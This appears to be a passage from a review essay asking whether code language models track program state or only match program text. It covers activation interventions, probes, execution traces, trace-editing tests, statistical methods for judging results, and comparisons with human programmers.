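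Suppose a model reads the price function with the input 5, 10, 12, 20 in one run and 5, 11, 12, 30 in another. The correct outputs are 32 and 53. After the second price, `total` is 0 in the first run and 11 in the second. Copying only the 11 into the first run should change its answer to 11 + 12 + 20, or 43, which neither run gives. If the answer becomes 53 instead, the researcher has probably copied the second run's final result.

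*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) used interchange interventions to study ordinary sentences. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but changing "successful" to "available" makes it refer to George. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know what can go wrong with a phone call. The researchers hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities that the model ALBERT gave to each name in its place. They then copied activations between the two versions, one word and one layer at a time, to see which copies shifted the probabilities towards the other name.

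They took 200 such pairs from existing collections of test sentences and adapted each to make controls. One control replaced the last word with a synonym, such as "accessible" for "available". Copying activations then had no significant effect, so the earlier effects didn't come from just any change of word. In another control, grammar alone gave the answer, because "They tried to call George but" can continue with "weren't" or "wasn't".

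In the grammar control, the information went mostly straight from the verb to the hidden pronoun. In the original pairs, it first spread to other parts of the sentence, such as the comma after a phrase, and reached the two names before the pronoun. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that the model may be building and using a rudimentary situation model.

They do not claim more than this. A model could choose "pie" over "boat" as the tasty thing without considering the rest of the sentence, although a further analysis suggested this was unlikely to be the main explanation. ALBERT also got both versions right in only 31.5% of the pairs, and the main analysis left out those it got wrong.

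The controls would suit programs well. A renamed program corresponds to the synonym, and copying activations from it should leave the output unchanged. An edit that changes the program's state corresponds to the word that changes who "he" refers to. Campos and colleagues warn that even a predicted change in output doesn't prove the model represents the variable in those activations, because the copied numbers may act through pathways the model doesn't normally use. They compare each intervention with one on a randomly chosen part of the activations.

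### When a readable answer becomes usable

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined probing and intervention to find out when a model can use an answer. They wrote 24,300 short Python programs whose answers were single digits and gave them to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to read the correct digit from the activation at the last position in the prompt.

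They also copied the activations from that position into a second run, where the prompt contained the question but not the code. If the model's remaining layers produced the digit from the copied activations, Chen and colleagues called the answer ready. A linear probe could typically read the answer before it was ready, with an average delay of 10.7 layers. In 16 models, the average delay was between 24% and 42% of the network's depth.

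The delay is direct evidence that information may be readable before it is usable. But it may overstate the problem, because in an ordinary run the later layers can still attend to the code, so they might use a partial answer that would be useless without it.

The two measurements showed that similar drops in accuracy came from different kinds of failure. When programs had four arithmetic steps instead of two, the share the model solved fell from 43% to 13%, and in many of the failures the right answer became ready but later layers changed it. When functions called one another three levels deep instead of one, the share fell from 61% to 2.5%, mostly because the answer became readable but never ready.

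Some of these cases could be luck, since the definition counts the first layer at which both measurements are right, and there are only ten digits. But the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required both to stay right for two or three layers in a row. They also put the earlier activations back into the later layers, which corrected 48% of the answers that the model had reached and then lost, and 22% to 38% of those that had never become ready.

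They then compared programs that used a loop with programs that wrote out the same updates one after another. Both have the same states and the same answer, so they differ only in wording and stated operations. The answer became readable at about the same layer in each, but it became ready more often in the loop version.

For 107 pairs in which two variables depended on each other, they traced the loop's advantage to the last few layers. Copying part of two late layers' output from the loop run into the other run closed 83% of the gap in how strongly the model favoured the right answer. Copying from an unrelated program closed 30% of it. The matched copies corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers, but the unrelated ones corrected none.

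This is good evidence that the model computes an answer from either wording and sometimes fails to carry it through to its output. It is weaker evidence about the intermediate states, because the probes targeted the final digit. A model could reach that digit by stepping through every update or by a shortcut, and the digit would be readable from its activations either way.

### What a variable does over a run

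In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable's role, a property between its value and the program's purpose. Jorma Sajaniemi, who studied how people learn programming, had classified variables into eleven roles by how their values change. A "gatherer" accumulates values, as `total` does. A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, such as the lowest price. The role doesn't depend on the variable's name, and a program that finds a minimum can share it with one that finds a maximum.

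The researchers wrote rules that label these roles automatically in real code, and trained probes on five models. They tested the probes on 4,238 pairs of variables, in which one variable was labeled with the role and the other looked similar but was not. The probes scored 0.90 on average, where guessing would score 0.50. Classifiers given only the variable's name or the preceding code scored lower for every role, but sometimes only slightly. For most-wanted holders, the classifier given only the preceding code scored 0.90 and the probes scored 0.95.

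Giving the variables neutral names hardly affected the probes. Edits that removed a variable's role were a harder test. The probes scored the original program higher than its edited version 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the classifier that read the code. But when each edited program was scored separately, the probes still classified the variable as having its old role in about 70% of cases. The activations reflected the change in behaviour, but also much that the two versions shared.

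The results also depended on where in the statement the probes read the activations. At the variable's own name, they could barely tell an original from its edited version, but by the end of the statement they scored 79% to 92% on the same test. In a line such as `total = total + price`, a model that reads from left to right processes the first `total` before the rest of the line. A tester who records activations only at a variable's name could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't track the variable.

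Vasson and colleagues then changed the activations of three of Google's Gemma models while the models wrote short programs. They added or removed directions associated with a role. They found most of these directions with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing a direction eliminated the role in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of those 244 programs passed their tests. Neither adding nor removing these directions changed roles in working programs clearly more often than random directions did.

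That doesn't mean the models ignore roles. The single features used for most of these interventions had identified roles much less accurately than the full probes, so they may have been a poor means of changing roles. Changing one variable's behaviour while keeping the rest of a program the same also usually breaks the program. A model might use roles to read code even if this method can't control the code it writes. Asking for the output of an existing program after changing the activations would test reading more directly. Replacing a variable's value midway through a program would be the closest test of program state, but neither Vasson and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues did this.

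### Models that write the state down

Written traces show a program's values in text, so researchers don't have to decode them from activations. *CWM* (2025) describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta's research team built to produce such traces and then released. Most code models learn from programs as text. Meta also trained this one on records of programs running, including more than 120 million traced Python functions, so that it would learn what code does as well as what it looks like.

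A trace alternates between the variables' values and the next line to run. For the price function with the prices 12 and 5, a simplified trace looks like this:

| Variables that have changed | Next line |
| --- | --- |
| `prices` is 12, 5 | `total = 0` |
| `total` is 0 | `for price in prices:` |
| `price` is 12 | `if price > 10:` |
| none | `total = total + price` |
| `total` is 12 | `for price in prices:` |
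| `price` is 5 | `if price > 10:` |
| none | `for price in prices:` |
| none | `return total` |

The model writes both columns itself, so it can make a mistake in either. Babak Rahmani examined these mistakes in *Debugging code world models*. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the model got 8.6% of the outputs wrong. In nearly half of those failures, the trace grew so long that the model ran out of space before the program finished.

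Other errors came from text values. Rahmani chained simple functions, passing the output of each to the next. With numbers, lists and other non-text values, the model was right on all 70 chains of five functions. With text, it was right on 75% of chains of two and 25% of chains of five, although it had scored 95% on the individual text functions. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 79% of the five-function chains right, so something made the later steps harder.

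Rahmani explains the errors by how models split text into tokens. The separator "-." is one token on its own, but within "a-.-.b" the same characters belong to different tokens, so a model that has to split the string at the separator may not find it. This explanation fits the errors, but Rahmani did not test it by changing the tokenization.

The most informative test used five variables that repeatedly exchanged values, in lines like `a, b, c = b, c, a`. The model's accuracy collapsed on programs of more than 64 such lines, usually because it wrote a next line that wasn't in the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and left the model to fill in the values, it got 90% of the final states right after 128 steps. If one error makes every later state wrong, the model made about one faulty update in 1,200.

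Rahmani concludes that the model tracks state well but fails at choosing the next action. However, program state also includes the current point in execution, which the model lost track of. It could update values reliably only while something else tracked that point.

This kind of network may also need the values written down to do the task at all. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, on sessions in which Python commands shuffled the values of five variables. It did well when the text showed values after every command and worse when they appeared less often. With commands that reassigned all five variables at once, it failed unless the text showed values after every command.

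A recurrent network, which updates a running summary with each token, learned the same task with gaps of up to eight commands and still succeeded on longer sessions. The researchers traced this ability to a single component. Restricting it lowered accuracy, while restricting any other component in the same layer had no effect. The Transformers were small, so the result doesn't show that large ones can't track state internally. Large models can predict the output of many short programs without writing anything first.

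### Whether answers follow the trace

A model that writes a correct trace and then a correct answer may have worked out the answer directly from the program, without using the trace. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Chain* by having twelve models each write a trace and an answer for programs from CRUXEval. The researchers then altered a value in the trace, or corrected a faulty trace, and asked for the answer again, keeping the program and input the same. A model that relied on the trace should now give the answer that the edited trace implied.

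| Model | Answers that match its own trace | Answers that match the edited trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 47% |

The largest Qwen model agreed with its own traces most often and followed edited ones least often. Somov and colleagues concluded that the more capable Qwen models bypass the trace and compute the answer from the program. The smallest models changed little, but they rarely derived the right answer from any trace.

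Ignoring an edited trace can be sensible, because the edit makes it contradict the program. The researchers therefore told two 8-billion-parameter models that someone might have altered the trace, and that they should still trust it over the program. This made little or no difference, so distrust of the trace is unlikely to explain those models' answers. It could still explain the much larger drop in the 235-billion-parameter model, which the researchers did not test this way.

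When models instead passed the trace to a tool that calculated the answer, most of the gap disappeared, so they could evidently read and copy the edited values. But the tool both did the calculation and prevented models from answering from the program, so we can't tell from this result whether the earlier failures came from calculating incorrectly or from answering from the program.

The models also answered with their built-in reasoning turned off, and models may follow written traces more often in other settings. *World Models in Words* (2026) tested models on physics questions about images and found that editing one physical quantity in a correct trace changed commercial models' answers 84% of the time. That test counted any change, whether or not the new answer followed from the edit. Physics questions about images may also be harder to answer without the trace than questions about short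 programs.

### A situation model or another text

A trace has the content that a situation model of a program should have. It includes the fact that `total` is 12 after the first price, which isn't written in any line of the code. A representation can be outside the network, just as a person who works through a program on paper is still tracking its state. The Code World Model seems to use the values it writes, since each new state builds on the last one written. Yamakoshi and colleagues had already suggested that larger models might set out their situation models in written reasoning.

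A good trace can also support answers about situations other than the one it describes. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) used mathematical word problems to test whether a written solution gave the right answer after a change to the question. Solutions that had reached the correct original answer gave the right answer to the changed question 78% of the time, compared with 7% for the others. Similarly, a program trace that supported the right prediction for a changed input would describe more than one run.

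But a trace is also a text, with its own surface form and textbase. Once it states that `total` is 12, the model can look up that value instead of inferring it, then read the next line and either copy 12 or add to it. Tracking state through a long program becomes a series of short reading tasks, each of which needs only the stated operations and the latest values. The typical failures also fit this description, since losing one's place and misreading a string of characters are errors in reading and copying.

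The trace has the same contents on both views, which differ only over whose representation it is. The edited traces offer a practical way to decide between them. If a model's answers change as an edit implies, the trace is part of how the model represents the run, and it makes sense to credit the state-tracking to the model and its notes together. If the answers stay the same, the trace is a by-product, and any situation model must be in the activations. By this test, the written state was mostly a by-product for the largest Qwen model, while Llama 3.1 70B relied on it about half the time.

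Even if a model relies on its trace, the trace would leave some abilities untested. A person who understands the price function can say what `total` will be after a thousand identical prices without listing a thousand states. The Code World Model's developers hope to build a version that can jump ahead to later lines or find an input that leads to a chosen state. A model that did either reliably on new programs couldn't be doing it by copying values from one line of a trace to the next.

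## Judging what a result shows

Suppose a model predicts the outputs of 400 programs, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 75% when a tester renames the variables. The model may have relied on the names. But its answers may also vary from one run to the next, it may have seen the original programs in training, or it may have followed the code correctly and then added two numbers wrongly. The tester needs to check each explanation separately and find out how people's accuracy changes after the same edit.

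### How much answers change by chance

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. A tester can measure this variation by giving the model every original program twice, in separate sessions with the same settings.

Suppose the model gets 320 of the 400 programs right the first time. When the tester repeats the identical question, the model gets 12 of those 320 wrong. With new variable names, it gets 30 of the 320 wrong. Since about 12 errors would be expected without renaming, renaming explains the other 18, which is a loss of about 6% of the right answers rather than 9%.

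The baseline, which comes from rerunning the same items unchanged, matters most when a tester retests only the items that a model got right, as Haroon and colleagues did in their debugging study, because chance can then only lower the score. When the tester retests every item, some wrong answers also become right, and the gains and losses should roughly cancel out if the items are unchanged.

A tester can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely token. Repeats then agree almost perfectly, but the model may have been close to giving another answer, and a slight edit could change it. In that case, a more useful baseline is an edit that should not matter, such as adding a blank line after the function.

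Rare errors also add up, so a model that is right 97% of the time gets four questions in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family.

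That gap probably overstates how inconsistent these models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the figure may not apply to code. The score also combines repeats with variants, so it doesn't show how much of the gap the variants caused. A tester can separate the two effects by also scoring repeats of a single question.

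### Comparing versions program by program

Of the 400 programs in the example, suppose renaming turns 30 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The net fall is 20 programs, or 5 percentage points. McNemar's test considers only the 40 programs whose result changed. If renaming made no difference, about half of them should have changed in each direction. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

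(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

An imbalance this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time (p is about 0.002). Treating the 80% and 75% as results from two separate sets of 400 programs would give a p of about 0.09. Pairing gives a clearer answer because it compares each program with itself, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between programs.

If the model's answers change from right to wrong on 90 programs and from wrong to right on 70, accuracy again falls by 5 points, but the statistic is only 2.5 and p is about 0.11. The tester should then compare these 160 changes with the repeat baseline. If a plain repeat also changes about 160 results, the edit may have done nothing. If it changes far fewer, the edit probably helps on some programs and hurts on others.

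McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so a tester can't count twelve versions of one program as twelve programs. The simplest remedy is to average the answers for each program first. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* instead uses a mixed-effects regression, which estimates each program's difficulty and each model's ability together with the effect of the edit. The paper also corrects for multiple comparisons, since a tester who tries 20 harmless edits should expect one to reach p = 0.05 by chance.

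### Ceilings, familiar programs and slips

A result can mislead whether or not it shows a reliable difference. The price function, which adds up the prices above 10, shows what control items could look like.

| Other explanation | Control item | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The items are too easy to show an effect | The same function with 40 prices instead of 4 | The edit lowers accuracy only on the longer list |
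| The model has seen the program before | A new, unpublished function of equal difficulty | The model does worse on the new function before any edit |
| The model made a slip of arithmetic | "What is 12 + 20?", with no program | The model gets the sum wrong too |

A model that scores 99% with both the original and the new names may still rely on names in harder programs. Very low scores can also hide a model's reliance on wording. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, a small model called Qwen3-0.6B scored between 5% and 6% however the researchers altered the programs, but this stability doesn't show that it ignored the wording. Choosing harder programs solves the problem of very high scores only if the tester then measures the model with new answers, because a program that the model failed by bad luck will look easier the next time.

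To check for exposure, the tester needs evidence that the new function is as hard as the published one. If it is, a model whose training ended before the original appeared should do equally well on both. Release dates are a poor guide to what a model was trained on. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* used a cut-off of May 2025 to control for exposure, but it included some later models and acknowledges that overlap with training data remains possible. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them. Without such controls, a result like GPT-5.2's 20-point fall on new inputs is hard to interpret.

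Slips in calculation are easiest to see in people. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave students a function that generates a sequence starting with 0, 0 and 1, in which each later number is the sum of the previous three. Only one of the twelve students who saw the function with its structure intact correctly answered that it returns 927 for the input 14. Most of the wrong answers were close to the input or small numbers such as 3 and 5, so the students who gave them had probably guessed rather than made a mistake late in the calculation.

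The same function returns 4 for the input 5, which takes almost no arithmetic to work out. A student who gets 4 but not 927 probably understood the rule and then slipped or gave up, while a student who gets neither may not have understood it. In another item, students gave the right words but forgot that the function returns them as a list. A tester can detect such format errors by marking the value and the format separately.

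Brain-imaging researchers use control items too. In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, expert programmers judged whether a proposed output was right for a short function. On control trials, they did a memory task with fake code. Comparing the two tasks helps separate understanding a program from looking at code-like text and remembering it.

### How people do when names mislead

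Nguyen and colleagues studied obfuscation, which means making code harder to read without changing what it does. Fifty computer science undergraduates each predicted the output of 12 short functions, with pencil and paper but no computer tools. The functions came from a set of 20, half in Python and half in JavaScript. Some versions of these functions had uninformative or misleading names, and others had disguised control flow, with the code split into pieces and extra instructions determining which piece ran next. No student saw two versions of the same function.

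*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* compares these students with seven small language models on the same functions. None of the models is newer than 2025. The table shows the students' accuracy next to that of the most accurate model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1.

| Version | Students, JavaScript | Students, Python | DeepSeek R1 7B, JavaScript | DeepSeek R1 7B, Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
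| Original | 43% | 38% | 58% | 70% |
| Uninformative names | 21% | 53% | 58% | 70% |
| Misleading names | 26% | 50% | 38% | 65% |
| Disguised control flow | 26% | 43% | 45% | 69% |
| Uninformative names and disguised control flow | 16% | 48% | 46% | 67% |

On the JavaScript functions, misleading names lowered the model's accuracy by 20 points and the students' by 17. If the model's drop proved that it has no situation model, the students' drop would prove the same about them. However, uninformative names lowered the students' accuracy just as much as misleading ones, but had no effect on the model. The model had difficulty only when the names contradicted the code, as Shen and colleagues' models did when choosing between descriptions.

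In Python, the students did better with uninformative or misleading names than with the original ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names had encouraged hasty assumptions, and that without them the students traced the code more carefully. The difference could also be due to chance, because each percentage for the students comes from about 60 answers, which gives a difference between two versions a margin of error of about 17 points. Across both languages, misleading names lowered the students' accuracy by only 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

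The students' difficulty with the altered functions showed mostly in their response times rather than their accuracy. They averaged 140 seconds on the original functions and about a minute longer on the altered ones. With misleading names, right answers tended to take longer than wrong ones, while in most other versions they were quicker. This fits the idea that people need time to set a misleading name aside, though slower students may also have been more careful in general. A model that must answer immediately can't take that time, so a fair comparison would let both people and models work through the program.

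These students are a weak standard for competence. They got only 40% of the original functions right, and half of them reported having no experience with Python, JavaScript or both. The most experienced students did better with misleading names (56%) than with the original ones (40%), but the published percentages correspond to 15 right answers out of 27 and 17 out of 42, a difference that could easily arise by chance. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* nevertheless concludes that experts rely less on names.

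More skilled readers also make mistakes when a program's wording misleads them. In *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, Bergum, Maurer and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to predict the outputs of short Java programs. Each program had a clean version and a confusing version that did the same thing. In one confusing version, an `else` belonged to the second of two `if` statements, but the indentation lined it up with the first. Java ignores indentation, so the program returned 3, but a reader who trusted the layout would answer 7.

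The participants got 88% of the clean programs right and 70% of the confusing ones, which also took them about a second longer. They could evidently follow such programs, yet a change that left the behaviour the same lowered their accuracy by 18 points. A similar fall in a model's accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that it lacks a situation model. It shows that wording affected the model's answers, as it also affects the answers of people who understand the code.

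### Whether people and models find the same programs hard

If models misread code for the same reasons as people, they should tend to fail on the same items. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* tests this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two groups put the items in the same order of difficulty and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation with the students was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the three other models.

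Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but got only 3% to 6% of the answers right, so a model can agree with people about difficulty and still be bad at the task. Part of the agreement may come from the choice of languages. The students and the strongest models all did better on Python overall, which would produce a positive correlation even if they found different Python programs hard. Calculating the correlation separately for each language would remove this effect. But students gave only about six answers for each version of a program, so their order of difficulty is rough, and the true agreement could be higher than these figures.

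The researchers also looked for confident misreading in nine models, using 50 other programs. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If misleading names usually produce confident mistakes, confidence in wrong answers should be higher with misleading names than with uninformative ones. It was higher on 24 of the programs and lower on 26, so there was no general effect.

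Confident errors were most common when the new names were far in meaning from the originals and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on the names. Under these conditions, 8 of 80 answers (10%) were both wrong and unusually confident, compared with 10 of 202 (5%) when both measures were low. The researchers conclude that misleading names cause confident errors only when the two conditions occur together, but with counts this small, the difference may be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues didn't ask the students how confident they were, so there is no human figure for comparison.

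### Form and meaning in programmers' brains

Brain recordings may show what programmers respond to while they read, before they give an answer. *The Story in the Code* (Kuo, 2023), a doctoral dissertation in psychology, concludes that programmers process the form and meaning of code as distinct sources of information. *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations* (Kuo and Prat, 2024) reports recordings from 45 Python programmers who read 160 lines of code, one item at a time. Some lines broke Python's grammar, some combined names whose ordinary meanings didn't fit together, some did both and some did neither.

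Names that didn't fit produced a more negative brain signal 300 to 500 milliseconds after they appeared. Readers of prose show the same response, called the N400, to the last word of "I take coffee with cream and dog". Grammatical errors produced a more positive signal at 500 to 800 milliseconds, called the P600, as they do in prose. More expert programmers responded more strongly to grammatical errors, but the response to names didn't depend reliably on expertise.

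Even skilled programmers respond to the ordinary meanings of names that have no effect on what the code does. This is further reason to expect a reader who understands programs to be somewhat sensitive to names. But the experiment isn't evidence for separate textbases and situation models, because it used "form" to mean valid grammar and "meaning" to mean mostly the associations of words. It also didn't vary a program's run-time behaviour while keeping its wording nearly the same.

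Bergum and colleagues also object that showing code one item at a time forces people to read in an unnatural order and gives them the same time for easy and hard parts. They instead showed whole programs and used eye tracking to find when a reader first looked at the confusing part. About 390 to 660 milliseconds later, confusing code produced a more positive signal at the front of the head than clean code. Unexpected but plausible words have a similar effect in prose, so the researchers suggest that readers were updating a situation model. That conclusion depends on the analogy with prose, since the signal doesn't show what the readers represented.

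### Whether any test can separate the levels

The most serious objection to these tests starts from the fact that nobody can observe understanding directly. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) describes code comprehension as a construct, a concept researchers use to make sense of behaviour. Most experiments don't define it and in effect treat it as whatever their tasks measure. The few studies that compared common measures of comprehension mostly found no correlation between them. If researchers can't agree on how to measure understanding in people, a score for a model's situation model may have no clear meaning.

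The objection is stronger for programs. A patient reader can derive every state from the text, so a good textbase is enough to answer any question about state. No edit changes the state without also changing the text. And for any fixed set of items, someone can imagine a collection of shortcuts that gives all the right answers.

Matching people's errors wouldn't show whether a model understands programs or matches their text. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on data from 160 psychology experiments. Across nine published studies of code comprehension, Centaur's predictions were closer to people's responses than the original Llama's were. Centaur's predictions also depended more on information about the task and less on people's earlier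 responses, so the improvement didn't come just from copying habits such as favouring one answer. But Lehmen and colleagues point out that such models don't explain the processes behind the behaviour they predict. A model could correctly predict a programmer's answer without processing the program as the programmer does.

The objection is right that these tests can't distinguish a reader who keeps a situation model ready from one who works out the values only when asked. Anderson and colleagues raised the same doubt about readers of prose. But Kintsch and Rawson treated the levels as kinds of information, which need not be stored separately. Tests of code models can similarly check whether answers depend on the values a program computes or on something that usually accompanies them. Wyrich argues that defining a concept lets researchers judge whether a measure fits it. Defining a program's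 situation as its run-time behaviour lets a tester check the answers by running the program.

One kind of change can't answer this question, but several can, because different shortcuts fail on different changes.

| How a reader answers | New input | Small change to what the code does | Misleading names | Swapped operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalls a published answer | Wrong | Wrong | Right, if the program still looks familiar | Wrong |
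| Guesses the purpose from the names | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Tracks values, but gives operators their usual meanings | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Tracks values under the rules given | Right | Right | Right | Right |

These readers are idealised, and each item's right answer must differ from the one the shortcut gives. A mixture of the first two methods would still fail when the code changes. A more elaborate shortcut would have to give the right outputs for unpublished programs with new inputs, altered conditions, misleading names and swapped operators. A rule that did this would have to use the same information as the program's states, so there would be little reason to call it a shortcut.

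Different tests support the same conclusion only if they measure the same thing. Wyrich describes measures that don't correlate, which is a reason to check. New inputs and small code changes both require a reader to work out new values, so a model that fails one on a given program should tend to fail the other. Those failures should overlap less with the ones that misleading names cause. If this pattern doesn't appear, a tester has no good reason to combine the scores into a claim about a situation model.

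Testing whether a code model understands programs or matches their text requires giving the same model the same programs with every kind of change. The tests also need to use different methods. If they all require the exact output in one format, a model that has trouble with that format will fail them all for that reason. Questions about values partway through a run, judgements of whether two programs are equivalent, and interventions on a model's activations don't all share that weakness.
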